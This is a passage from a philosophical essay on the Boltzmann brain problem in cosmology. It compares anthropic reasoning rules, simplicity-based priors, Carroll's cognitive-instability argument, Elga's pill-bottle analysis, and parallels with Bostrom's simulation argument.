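where D_A and D_B are the numbers of observers with exactly your data on each theory. The reference class has cancelled out, provided that it includes all of them.

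FNC avoids the problem of the presumptuous philosopher for Jovians but not in general, so Carroll's statement that it avoids the problem is too broad. A universe with more humanlike observers has more chances to contain somebody with your exact memories, so FNC usually favours it, as SIA does. Neal accepts this when the theories differ in how densely observers are packed, but thinks the presumptuous philosopher story supports no clear conclusion when they differ in the size of the universe. FNC stops favouring the larger population only when the universe is big enough to make duplicates of you likely, because the probability that somebody has your memories cannot rise above one. Neal mostly sets aside such universes, where Bostrom's original difficulty remains: every theory makes it certain that someone has your data.

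Universe B is large enough to contain such duplicates. Carroll expects at most about one ordinary observer with exactly his data in a region the size of our observable universe, but fluctuations produce vast numbers of others with the same data. If universe B is real, he is almost certainly one of the observers produced by fluctuations. On his analysis, our experience is no evidence against universe B. He rejects universe B because nobody could justifiably believe in it.

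### Orderly experience as evidence

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, replied that our experience is evidence against such a universe. Page's evidence is that what we observe in a single moment is orderly. Chance can put a brain into any state, and far more of those states are jumbled than coherent.

Let N_O be the number of possible orderly observations and N_D the number of disordered ones. In a theory with only ordinary observers, all observations are orderly, so each has a probability of 1/N_O. A second theory adds Boltzmann brains, with observations spread evenly over every possibility. If the brains are numerous enough, the probability of any particular orderly observation falls to about 1/(N_O + N_D). The first theory is therefore favoured by a factor of about

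1 + N_D/N_O.

Beyond a certain point, more brains don't change the proportion of observations that are orderly, so the number of brains has dropped out of the formula. False memories don't matter either, because the argument doesn't rely on a second observation. Bostrom's 2002 book *Anthropic Bias* had already used this reasoning in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, where he points out that the first conscious brain to emerge from random lumps of matter would most likely be in some "totally weird psychedelic" state.

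Page acknowledges that theories that predict many Boltzmann brains often seem simpler than theories that don't, and so may deserve higher priors. The factor above has to outweigh that advantage. Page gives no figure for N_D/N_O but considers it so large that a suitable theory that avoids Boltzmann brains should not be hard to find.

### The three rules compared

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of rule. A small universe contains 1,000 humans, each with a different orderly experience. A large universe contains the same 1,000 humans and 10^24 Boltzmann brains, spread evenly over 10^12 possible experiences, including the humans' 1,000. Each experience therefore belongs to 10^12 brains. You initially considered the two universes equally likely, and you have one of the humans' orderly experiences.

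Under SSA, the likelihood is the fraction of observers who have your experience, which is one in 10^3 in the small universe and about one in 10^12 in the large one. SIA multiplies these fractions by the total numbers of observers, about 10^3 and 10^24, which gives 1 and 10^12. Under FNC, all that matters is whether somebody has your experience, and somebody does in both universes.

| Rule | Which universe your experience favours | Chance that you are a brain |
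|---|---|---|
| SSA | The small one, by about 10^9 | About one in 10^9 |
| SIA | The large one, by about 10^12 | All but about two in 10^12 |
| FNC | Neither | About one half |

FNC is exactly neutral here only because each human has a different experience. If the humans' experiences were assigned at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that someone in the small universe had your experience would be 63 per cent, and FNC would favour the large universe by a factor of about 1.6.

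If you are in the large universe, the rules all imply that you are almost certainly a brain, because one human and 10^12 brains have your experience there. Page's argument makes the large universe improbable, but it doesn't help someone who has other reasons to believe in that universe avoid this conclusion.

The example also shows that the standard argument overstates the evidence by a factor of 10^12. If you could know that you were human, that would favour the small universe by a factor of 10^21, since only one observer in 10^21 is human in the large one. Your experience favours it by a factor of only 10^9. The extra factor of 10^12 is the number of brains that share your experience. The standard argument wrongly assumes you can rule out being one of them.

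Even the factor of 10^9 depends on the reference class. If the class includes only observers with orderly experiences, one in 1,000 of them has your experience in either universe, so SSA favours neither universe. The chapter in *Anthropic Bias* argues that a reference class must include some observers whose experiences differ slightly from yours, because otherwise a reading of 2.7 degrees could not favour T1. But a class of all orderly observers meets that requirement. Page's result requires including the jumbled brains, and a critic could reply that a momentary jumble of sensations is no more relevant to us than a Jovian is. This seems to me the weakest point in Page's case.

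### Simplicity instead of counting

All three rules, as used here, treat everyone who shares your experience as equally likely to be you. Two papers from 2026 reject this assumption and base expectations on simplicity instead. Both use a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, which assigns each string of data the probability that a computer able to run any program would produce it from a program written by coin tosses. A string that a short program can produce is more probable than one that needs a long program, because each extra bit of program halves the probability. To predict what comes next, one compares the probabilities of the possible continuations.

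In *Realism about the external world* (2026), the physicist Markus Müller defends a theory called Algorithmic Idealism, and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen attacks it. According to the theory, you are at each moment a pattern of information, which includes your unconscious memories. An ordinary brain and a Boltzmann brain may both carry this pattern, but there is no fact about which of them is you. Müller compares the question to asking whether the number five is really the fingers of your left hand or your right.

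There is still a fact about what you should expect next, and Müller uses Solomonoff's method, which gives more weight to shorter programs, to find it. A program that produces an ordinary life and then more of the same is shorter than one that produces an ordinary life and then sudden disintegration. You should therefore expect life to continue as usual, however many Boltzmann brains the universe contains. So cosmologists cannot reject a theory because of the number of Boltzmann brains it predicts.

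Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, reach the same conclusion from machine learning. They start from the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that data alone never favour one prediction over another. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range, and you have seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit the data, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. Guessing that the function maps 0 to 0 is reasonable only if you preferred simple functions from the start.

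Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the Boltzmann brain problem is an instance of this. Someone who considers all possible futures equally likely must expect the order in their past to disappear immediately, even in a universe without Boltzmann brains. Knowing physics doesn't help much. A reasoner might know the laws of physics and have a gigabyte of memory in a known state, but consider every arrangement of the rest of the universe equally likely. By the second law of thermodynamics, this reasoner's beliefs can never move more than a gigabyte of information away from thermal equilibrium, which is far too little to establish that there are planets or stars. Ebtekar and colleagues attribute the problem to the assumption that all arrangements are equally likely, so they see no reason to judge a cosmology by how many Boltzmann brains it contains.

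McQueen raises two objections to Müller's version. One is that it's unclear what the probabilities are probabilities of. If a self jumps from one pattern to the next, the patterns it leaves behind seem to have no self. If there are only patterns, outside space and time, nothing seems to join them into a person to whom anything could happen. Müller answers that quantum theory also makes successful predictions even though physicists disagree about what its probabilities mean, but he agrees that this part of his own theory needs more work. The comparison makes his theory look better than it should, because physicists can check quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment in public, while Müller's predictions are in general private.

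McQueen's other objection is that the pattern may contain information the brain is not aware of. Müller has used the example of an insect walking towards the edge of a table, whose nervous system may carry traces of the edge without the insect being aware of it, to explain why a fall could be likely. A Boltzmann brain might likewise carry traces of the void around it, and the simple prediction would then be that it disintegrates. Müller replies that nearly all Boltzmann brains are almost uncorrelated with their surroundings, because chance produced both independently. This reply may not be enough, because a brain with no blood supply is about to fail whatever surrounds it, and the missing blood is a fact about the brain itself. McQueen and Müller agree that the theory still has to explain how people should form expectations when they know only the conscious part of their own pattern.

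A more general difficulty is that simplicity depends on the language of description. A function that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable choice of language can make almost any preference look like a preference for simplicity. They therefore measure simplicity relative to the information and computing tools a reasoner already has. They prove that, under one standard way of scoring predictions, a rival method can outperform theirs only to the extent that its program already contains information about the data. This result limits how much better another predictor could do, but it doesn't show that the world is orderly. Ebtekar and colleagues say that we cannot be sure the world has any structure, and that every useful method of prediction starts with a bias it could not have learned from data.

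## Should a theory be rejected for making its own evidence untrustworthy?

Carroll rejects universe B because anyone who came to believe in it would lose every reason for doing so.

### Carroll's argument

Carroll reasons roughly as follows:

1. Astronomical data and physical reasoning persuade you that the universe fluctuates and will last as long as universe B.
2. In such a universe, almost every observer with exactly your memories and perceptions is a fluctuation.
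3. Nothing you can check distinguishes you from the others, so you are almost certainly a fluctuation too.
4. Chance produced everything a fluctuation seems to know, so its beliefs about anything beyond its immediate surroundings have no connection with the facts.
5. Those beliefs include your memories of the data, your knowledge of physics and the calculation behind step 2. You therefore have no reason to trust them, and no reason to accept the theory.

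Anyone who gives up the theory at this point can trust telescope observations again, and those observations lead back to step 1. This is what Carroll means by "cognitively unstable", a phrase he credits to the philosopher David Albert.

Looking again doesn't remove the circularity, because in universe B nearly everyone who remembers a second look is a fluctuation too. Since no observation can count against the theory, Carroll sets its prior probability at zero or very close to it. He thinks it unreasonable to give much credence to a theory under which nobody is entitled to give much credence to anything. He admits that the theory could still be true.

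A less drastic response is to keep the theory and assign a near-zero prior only to being a fluctuation oneself. Carroll objects that this rule, like the distribution that favours ordinary observers, depends on a fact no observer can check. He adds that no sharp line separates the deceived from everyone else. Plenty of ordinary people have false memories or mistaken ideas about physics, and some observers who began as fluctuations will find out when the microwave background vanishes from their telescopes. He sees no good reason to assume in advance that we are not such observers.

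### Unbelievable but possibly true

In general, the fact that nobody could justifiably believe a claim is not a reason to think it false. For example, nobody could justifiably believe the statement "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and nobody has any reason to think so," because a reason to believe the whole statement would also be a reason to believe its first half, which would make the second half false. The same is true if "odd" replaces "even". Yet one of the two statements is almost certainly true, so a rule that gave near-zero priors to every claim nobody could justifiably believe would be wrong about one of them.

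Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, cites a less artificial case from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, in which someone controls all the evidence you receive, including any evidence about that control. You could never have evidence-based reasons to believe this, but the idea might be fairly plausible in itself and explain what you see. Kotzen concludes that instability and a low prior are different properties, even if they often go together.

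Carroll's defence is partly pragmatic. He argues that cosmologists should modify a theory that would make science impossible, or look for a better one. That is a good reason to work on other theories, but it is much harder to see how it could be evidence that the vacuum will decay or that dark energy will fade.

Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, similarly distinguish an argument from its conclusion. Our records of past experiments support the known laws of physics only if we assume the records are reliable, and that assumption also implies that we are not Boltzmann brains. Without it, we have no evidence for the laws and therefore no argument that we are Boltzmann brains. They conclude that this instability defeats one argument for the Boltzmann brain hypothesis but does not show that the hypothesis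 is false.

Wolpert and colleagues find that the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the past hypothesis each depend on an assumption about which moments' entropy to hold fixed. The statistical laws for entropy work the same way in both directions of time, so they give no particular history until you specify the entropy at one or more moments. If you specify only today's low value, the laws imply that entropy was almost certainly higher in the past, as it would have been if we were a fluctuation. If you specify only the value at the Big Bang, you get the past hypothesis and the second law. Wolpert and colleagues argue that physics doesn't require either choice and that, to be consistent, we should fix every value for which we have reliable evidence, which here means both. Doing so contradicts the Boltzmann brain hypothesis as they define it, although for some values entropy would still have been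 higher in the very recent past than it is now. But the evidence about the Big Bang consists of present-day records, so this does not help someone who already doubts those records.

### Elga's pill bottle

Elga (2025) argues in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that the instability is an illusion. In his test case, you swallow a pill from a bottle that you are fairly sure contains aspirin. You then read the label, which says the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions when they read pill bottles. If you trust your eyes, you should conclude that you have taken a drug that makes them untrustworthy. If you don't, you seem to lose your only reason for thinking that you took it.

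Elga shows that the right conclusion depends on what you believed before you looked. Let L be the claim that you took Labelscramble, and E the experience of seeing that label. In the simplest version, you were certain beforehand that the label was accurate, that no other hallucinogen was around and that your eyesight was otherwise perfect. You could not then have had this experience without taking the drug, so

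P(E and not-L) = 0, and therefore P(L | E) = 1.

You should be certain that you took Labelscramble because only the drug could have produced this experience. This reason doesn't rely on your being able to read labels. Elga thinks the case seems unstable because people find it strange that a faculty can provide evidence both that it is faulty and that it happens to be right this time.

A more realistic version allows many "fishy" possibilities, such as another hallucinogen, a randomly labelled bottle or failing eyesight. Suppose there are 50 of these, including Labelscramble, each with a prior of one in a thousand and each equally likely to produce the experience. Suppose too that the experience would be far less likely if none of them were true. After looking, you should be almost certain that something is wrong, but give each explanation a probability of only about 2 per cent. You should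 therefore doubt that you took Labelscramble, and you can do so without trusting the label.

Elga's third version keeps these possibilities but changes the hallucinations. A randomly labelled bottle always carries the label of a real drug, while Labelscramble now makes people see 100 random characters, which are nearly always gibberish. The ratio P(E | L) / P(E | not-L) is now tiny. With 10,000 real drugs and 27 possible characters, for example, random labelling would produce any particular label one time in 10^4, but the drug would produce any particular string only about one time in 10^143. Seeing a label that reads "Labelscramble" is therefore almost decisive evidence that you did not take Labelscramble, though it is still strong evidence that something is wrong.

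### From pills to universes

Elga then applies the same method to cosmology. A small universe contains no Boltzmann brains, and a large one contains so many that they make up nearly all the observers with your evidence. E now stands for everything you have experienced, including the apparent astronomical data favouring a large universe.

Much depends on a principle of indifference, which says that you are equally likely to be any of the observers in your universe who share your evidence. If the principle is false, you may be able to believe in a large universe and remain confident that you are human, and there is no instability. If it is true, P(human | E and large) is close to zero. Since

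P(large and human | E) = P(large | E) × P(human | E and large),

you should be almost certain that you are not a human in a large universe. You could still be a human in a small universe or a brain in a large one.

A human in a small universe would be unlikely to find misleading evidence for a large one. But a Boltzmann brain is even less likely to have your experience, because (as Page argued) its experiences could be almost anything. In the invented example used earlier, 1,000 of the 10^12 possible experiences were orderly. Suppose that a human in a small universe is a million times less likely to have your misleading experience than a typical orderly one. The human's probability of having it is then about 10^−9, compared with 10^−12 for a brain, so your experience favours the small universe by a factor of about 1,000. The reasonable conclusion is that the universe is small, even though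 the astronomical data, taken at face value, support a large one.

Elga next supposes that the astronomical data are strong enough to reverse this factor. You are then more likely to be a Boltzmann brain than a human in a small universe, but you could also be insane, the victim of an elaborate conspiracy or a brain in a vat. These possibilities may explain your experience at least as well, so you should be confident that something is badly wrong, but not that you are a Boltzmann brain. Finally, he supposes that your experience is vastly more likely if you are a Boltzmann brain than on any rival hypothesis, though he finds this implausible. You could then reasonably conclude that you are one because of this difference in likelihoods, which doesn't depend on your having done any astronomy.

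Elga does not claim to settle how we should react to the cosmological evidence. He takes no position on the indifference principle, and his calculation implicitly uses an updating rule similar to the self-sampling assumption. Maggiani points out that under a different rule, the self-indication assumption, even a medieval peasant looking at an oddly shaped cloud would have massive evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains, because such a universe contains so many observers with the peasant's experience. The peasant's beliefs might be stable, but they would be thoroughly sceptical.

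The Labelscramble pill also differs from the Boltzmann brain case because it affects only your eyesight. You can still rely on your memory and your ability to calculate, while Carroll's fifth step casts doubt on both. According to Maggiani, an earlier draft of Elga's paper dealt with memory by having people update on the fact that they seem to remember something, rather than on what they seem to remember. The doubt about calculation remains. Elga assumes that you are rational, but a Boltzmann brain that has just carried out his argument has no particular reason to think that it did so correctly.

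### Other replies

Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, reaches Carroll's conclusion without a special prior. He distinguishes primary evidence, such as astronomers' measurements, from proximal evidence, such as the papers, textbooks and memories through which we know about those measurements. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, summarise his proof as making two assumptions: given our proximal evidence, that evidence is very probably reliable, but given both the evidence and the self-undermining theory, it is very probably unreliable. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that your records are reliable, but would be 99 per cent sure that they were unreliable if the theory were true. The theory's probability can then be at most 0.01/0.99, or about one per cent, because a higher probability would imply more doubt about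 the records than you have.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield note that a sceptic would deny that the records are probably reliable. The proof also doesn't obviously apply to someone who looks into space and sees it full of Boltzmann brains, because there may then be no separate records to distrust.

Their own view is that you can accept the theory and remain confident that you are human. They compare the two possibilities using Bayes's rule:

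P(brain | E) / P(human | E) = P(brain) / P(human) × P(E | brain) / P(E | human).

Dogramaci and Schoenfield assume that you had good reason to think you were human before you learned any cosmology. Your evidence could change your mind only if a Boltzmann brain were far more likely than a human to have it. In fact a brain is less likely to have it, because a brain's experiences could be almost anything. The evidence may show that there are countless brains without making it any more likely that you are one. They think this seems wrong partly because people falsely assume that if A supports B and B supports C, then A supports C. Learning that a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it more likely that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 makes 3 or 4 more likely, but a ball on 1 or 2 cannot be on 3 or 4.

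This position requires Dogramaci and Schoenfield to reject the indifference principle, which they think has absurd consequences. They consider a case in which you examine a huge number of brains that share all your evidence and find that every one is a Boltzmann brain. They show that, given one further assumption they find very plausible, the principle would still prevent you from being even 50 per cent confident that the vast majority of such brains are Boltzmann brains. This holds even if you suppose that you are a reliable observer. Maggiani defends the principle with an argument from the philosopher David Builes. Two observers in the same universe with the same evidence agree on every fact except which of them they are, so it is hard to see how simplicity or explanatory power could favour being one rather than the other.

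Even if Dogramaci and Schoenfield are right, their argument justifies less than Carroll wants. They count anyone who is not massively deceived about nearby surroundings as an ordinary observer, even someone in a galaxy that formed by fluctuation. They say explicitly that they are defending perception and not any claim about the origins of our galaxy, but the evidence for a cosmological theory depends on such claims.

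Externalists about evidence face a similar limitation. On their view, a person who sees a table has evidence that a lone brain lacks, however alike their experiences feel, so our evidence already excludes being a brain in a void. It does not so easily exclude being in what Saad's *Lessons from the Void* calls a "Boltzmann bubble", a larger fluctuation whose inhabitants have working bodies and may handle real tables. Saad's own externalism is about consciousness, and suggests that a brain might need the right connection to its surroundings, perhaps including an evolutionary history, to have any experiences. Small bubbles would then contain no conscious observers. People in larger ones might have mostly true everyday beliefs, but their astronomy would probably be untrustworthy, so the instability would remain. To remove it, Saad proposes a more radical theory in which each person's experiences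 depend on the state of the whole universe.

Maggiani thinks the problem shows only that the standard cosmology is incomplete. Physicists successfully treat a solid as continuous even though this description fails at the scale of atoms, about 0.1 nanometres. The standard cosmology could likewise be accurate for the times we can observe but fail long before Boltzmann brains become common. Astronomical data would then support it within that range, but would never make it much more probable that it holds forever. A deeper theory in which the vacuum decays or dark energy changes might replace it.

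This avoids both a zero prior and the need to abandon a successful theory. But knowing that a theory may fail in the distant future does not tell us how it will fail, and some of its possible replacements also produce Boltzmann brains. Maggiani accepts that the combined prior of these replacements might not be low, even if each has a low prior. Ruling them all out requires assuming that we probably don't live in a universe that one of them describes, and he does not claim to justify that assumption.

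### Does the same objection apply to the simulation argument?

Bostrom made a similar argument about computers in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He assumed that a suitably programmed computer could be conscious and that an advanced civilisation could run detailed simulations of its own ancestors. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand runs a million such simulations, each with as many people as its real history. There would be about 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, and 99.9 per cent of people with experiences like ours would be simulated. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach this stage, almost none that reach it run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one.

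Like the argument about Boltzmann brains, the simulation argument counts the observers whose experience matches ours and treats us as a random draw from them. In *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, Lyle Crawford (2013) objected by constructing a parallel argument that we are freak observers. The two conclusions conflict, so anyone who accepts one argument needs a reason to reject the other. In universe B, simple counting would favour the conclusion that we are Boltzmann brains, because they far outnumber ordinary observers and simulated people, even on Carroll's most generous estimate.

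Both arguments also rest on evidence that their conclusions may discredit. Bostrom bases his estimate of what future computers could do on physics as we observe it, but if we are simulated, the computer that runs us may obey different laws. Bostrom's argument also requires us to have good evidence about the physical limits of computation but no good evidence about whether our own bodies are biological. In *On the "Simulation Argument" and Selective Scepticism* (2013), Jonathan Birch calls this selective scepticism and sees no good reason to trust our observations about one and not the other.

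But the damage is much less severe than for Boltzmann brains. A simulation can run for billions of simulated years under regular laws. Its inhabitants can have stable surroundings, and their memories and laboratory notebooks can be real records of earlier events in the simulation. They can therefore test predictions and learn the laws of their world, whereas Carroll claims in his fourth step that a fluctuation cannot. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers goes further and argues that simulated tables and trees are real objects made of digital information, so most of what simulated people ordinarily believe is true. He estimates a probability of around 25 per cent that we are in a simulation.

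The world outside the simulation remains in doubt, and how much depends on the type of simulation. A simulation of the simulators' own ancestors would presumably copy their physics at least roughly, so its inhabitants would have some evidence about what real computers can do. Bostrom's argument is about simulations of this type, so believing its conclusion would not destroy all the support for its premises. A simulation with invented physics would give its inhabitants no such evidence. One that started this morning with ready-made memories would leave them as wrong about yesterday as any Boltzmann observer. The charge of self-undermining applies to these last two cases, but not to the simulation argument as a whole.

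Carroll's remedy works badly when applied to other cases. Maggiani reports an example from Elga's earlier draft, in which humanity builds a system that will create a multitude of misled simulated people if, and only if, its sensors detect a nuclear war. If we give a near-zero prior to any world in which misled observers are the majority, we should be almost certain that there will be no nuclear war once the system is running. Either something would mysteriously stop anyone from building it, or building it would reliably prevent nuclear war.
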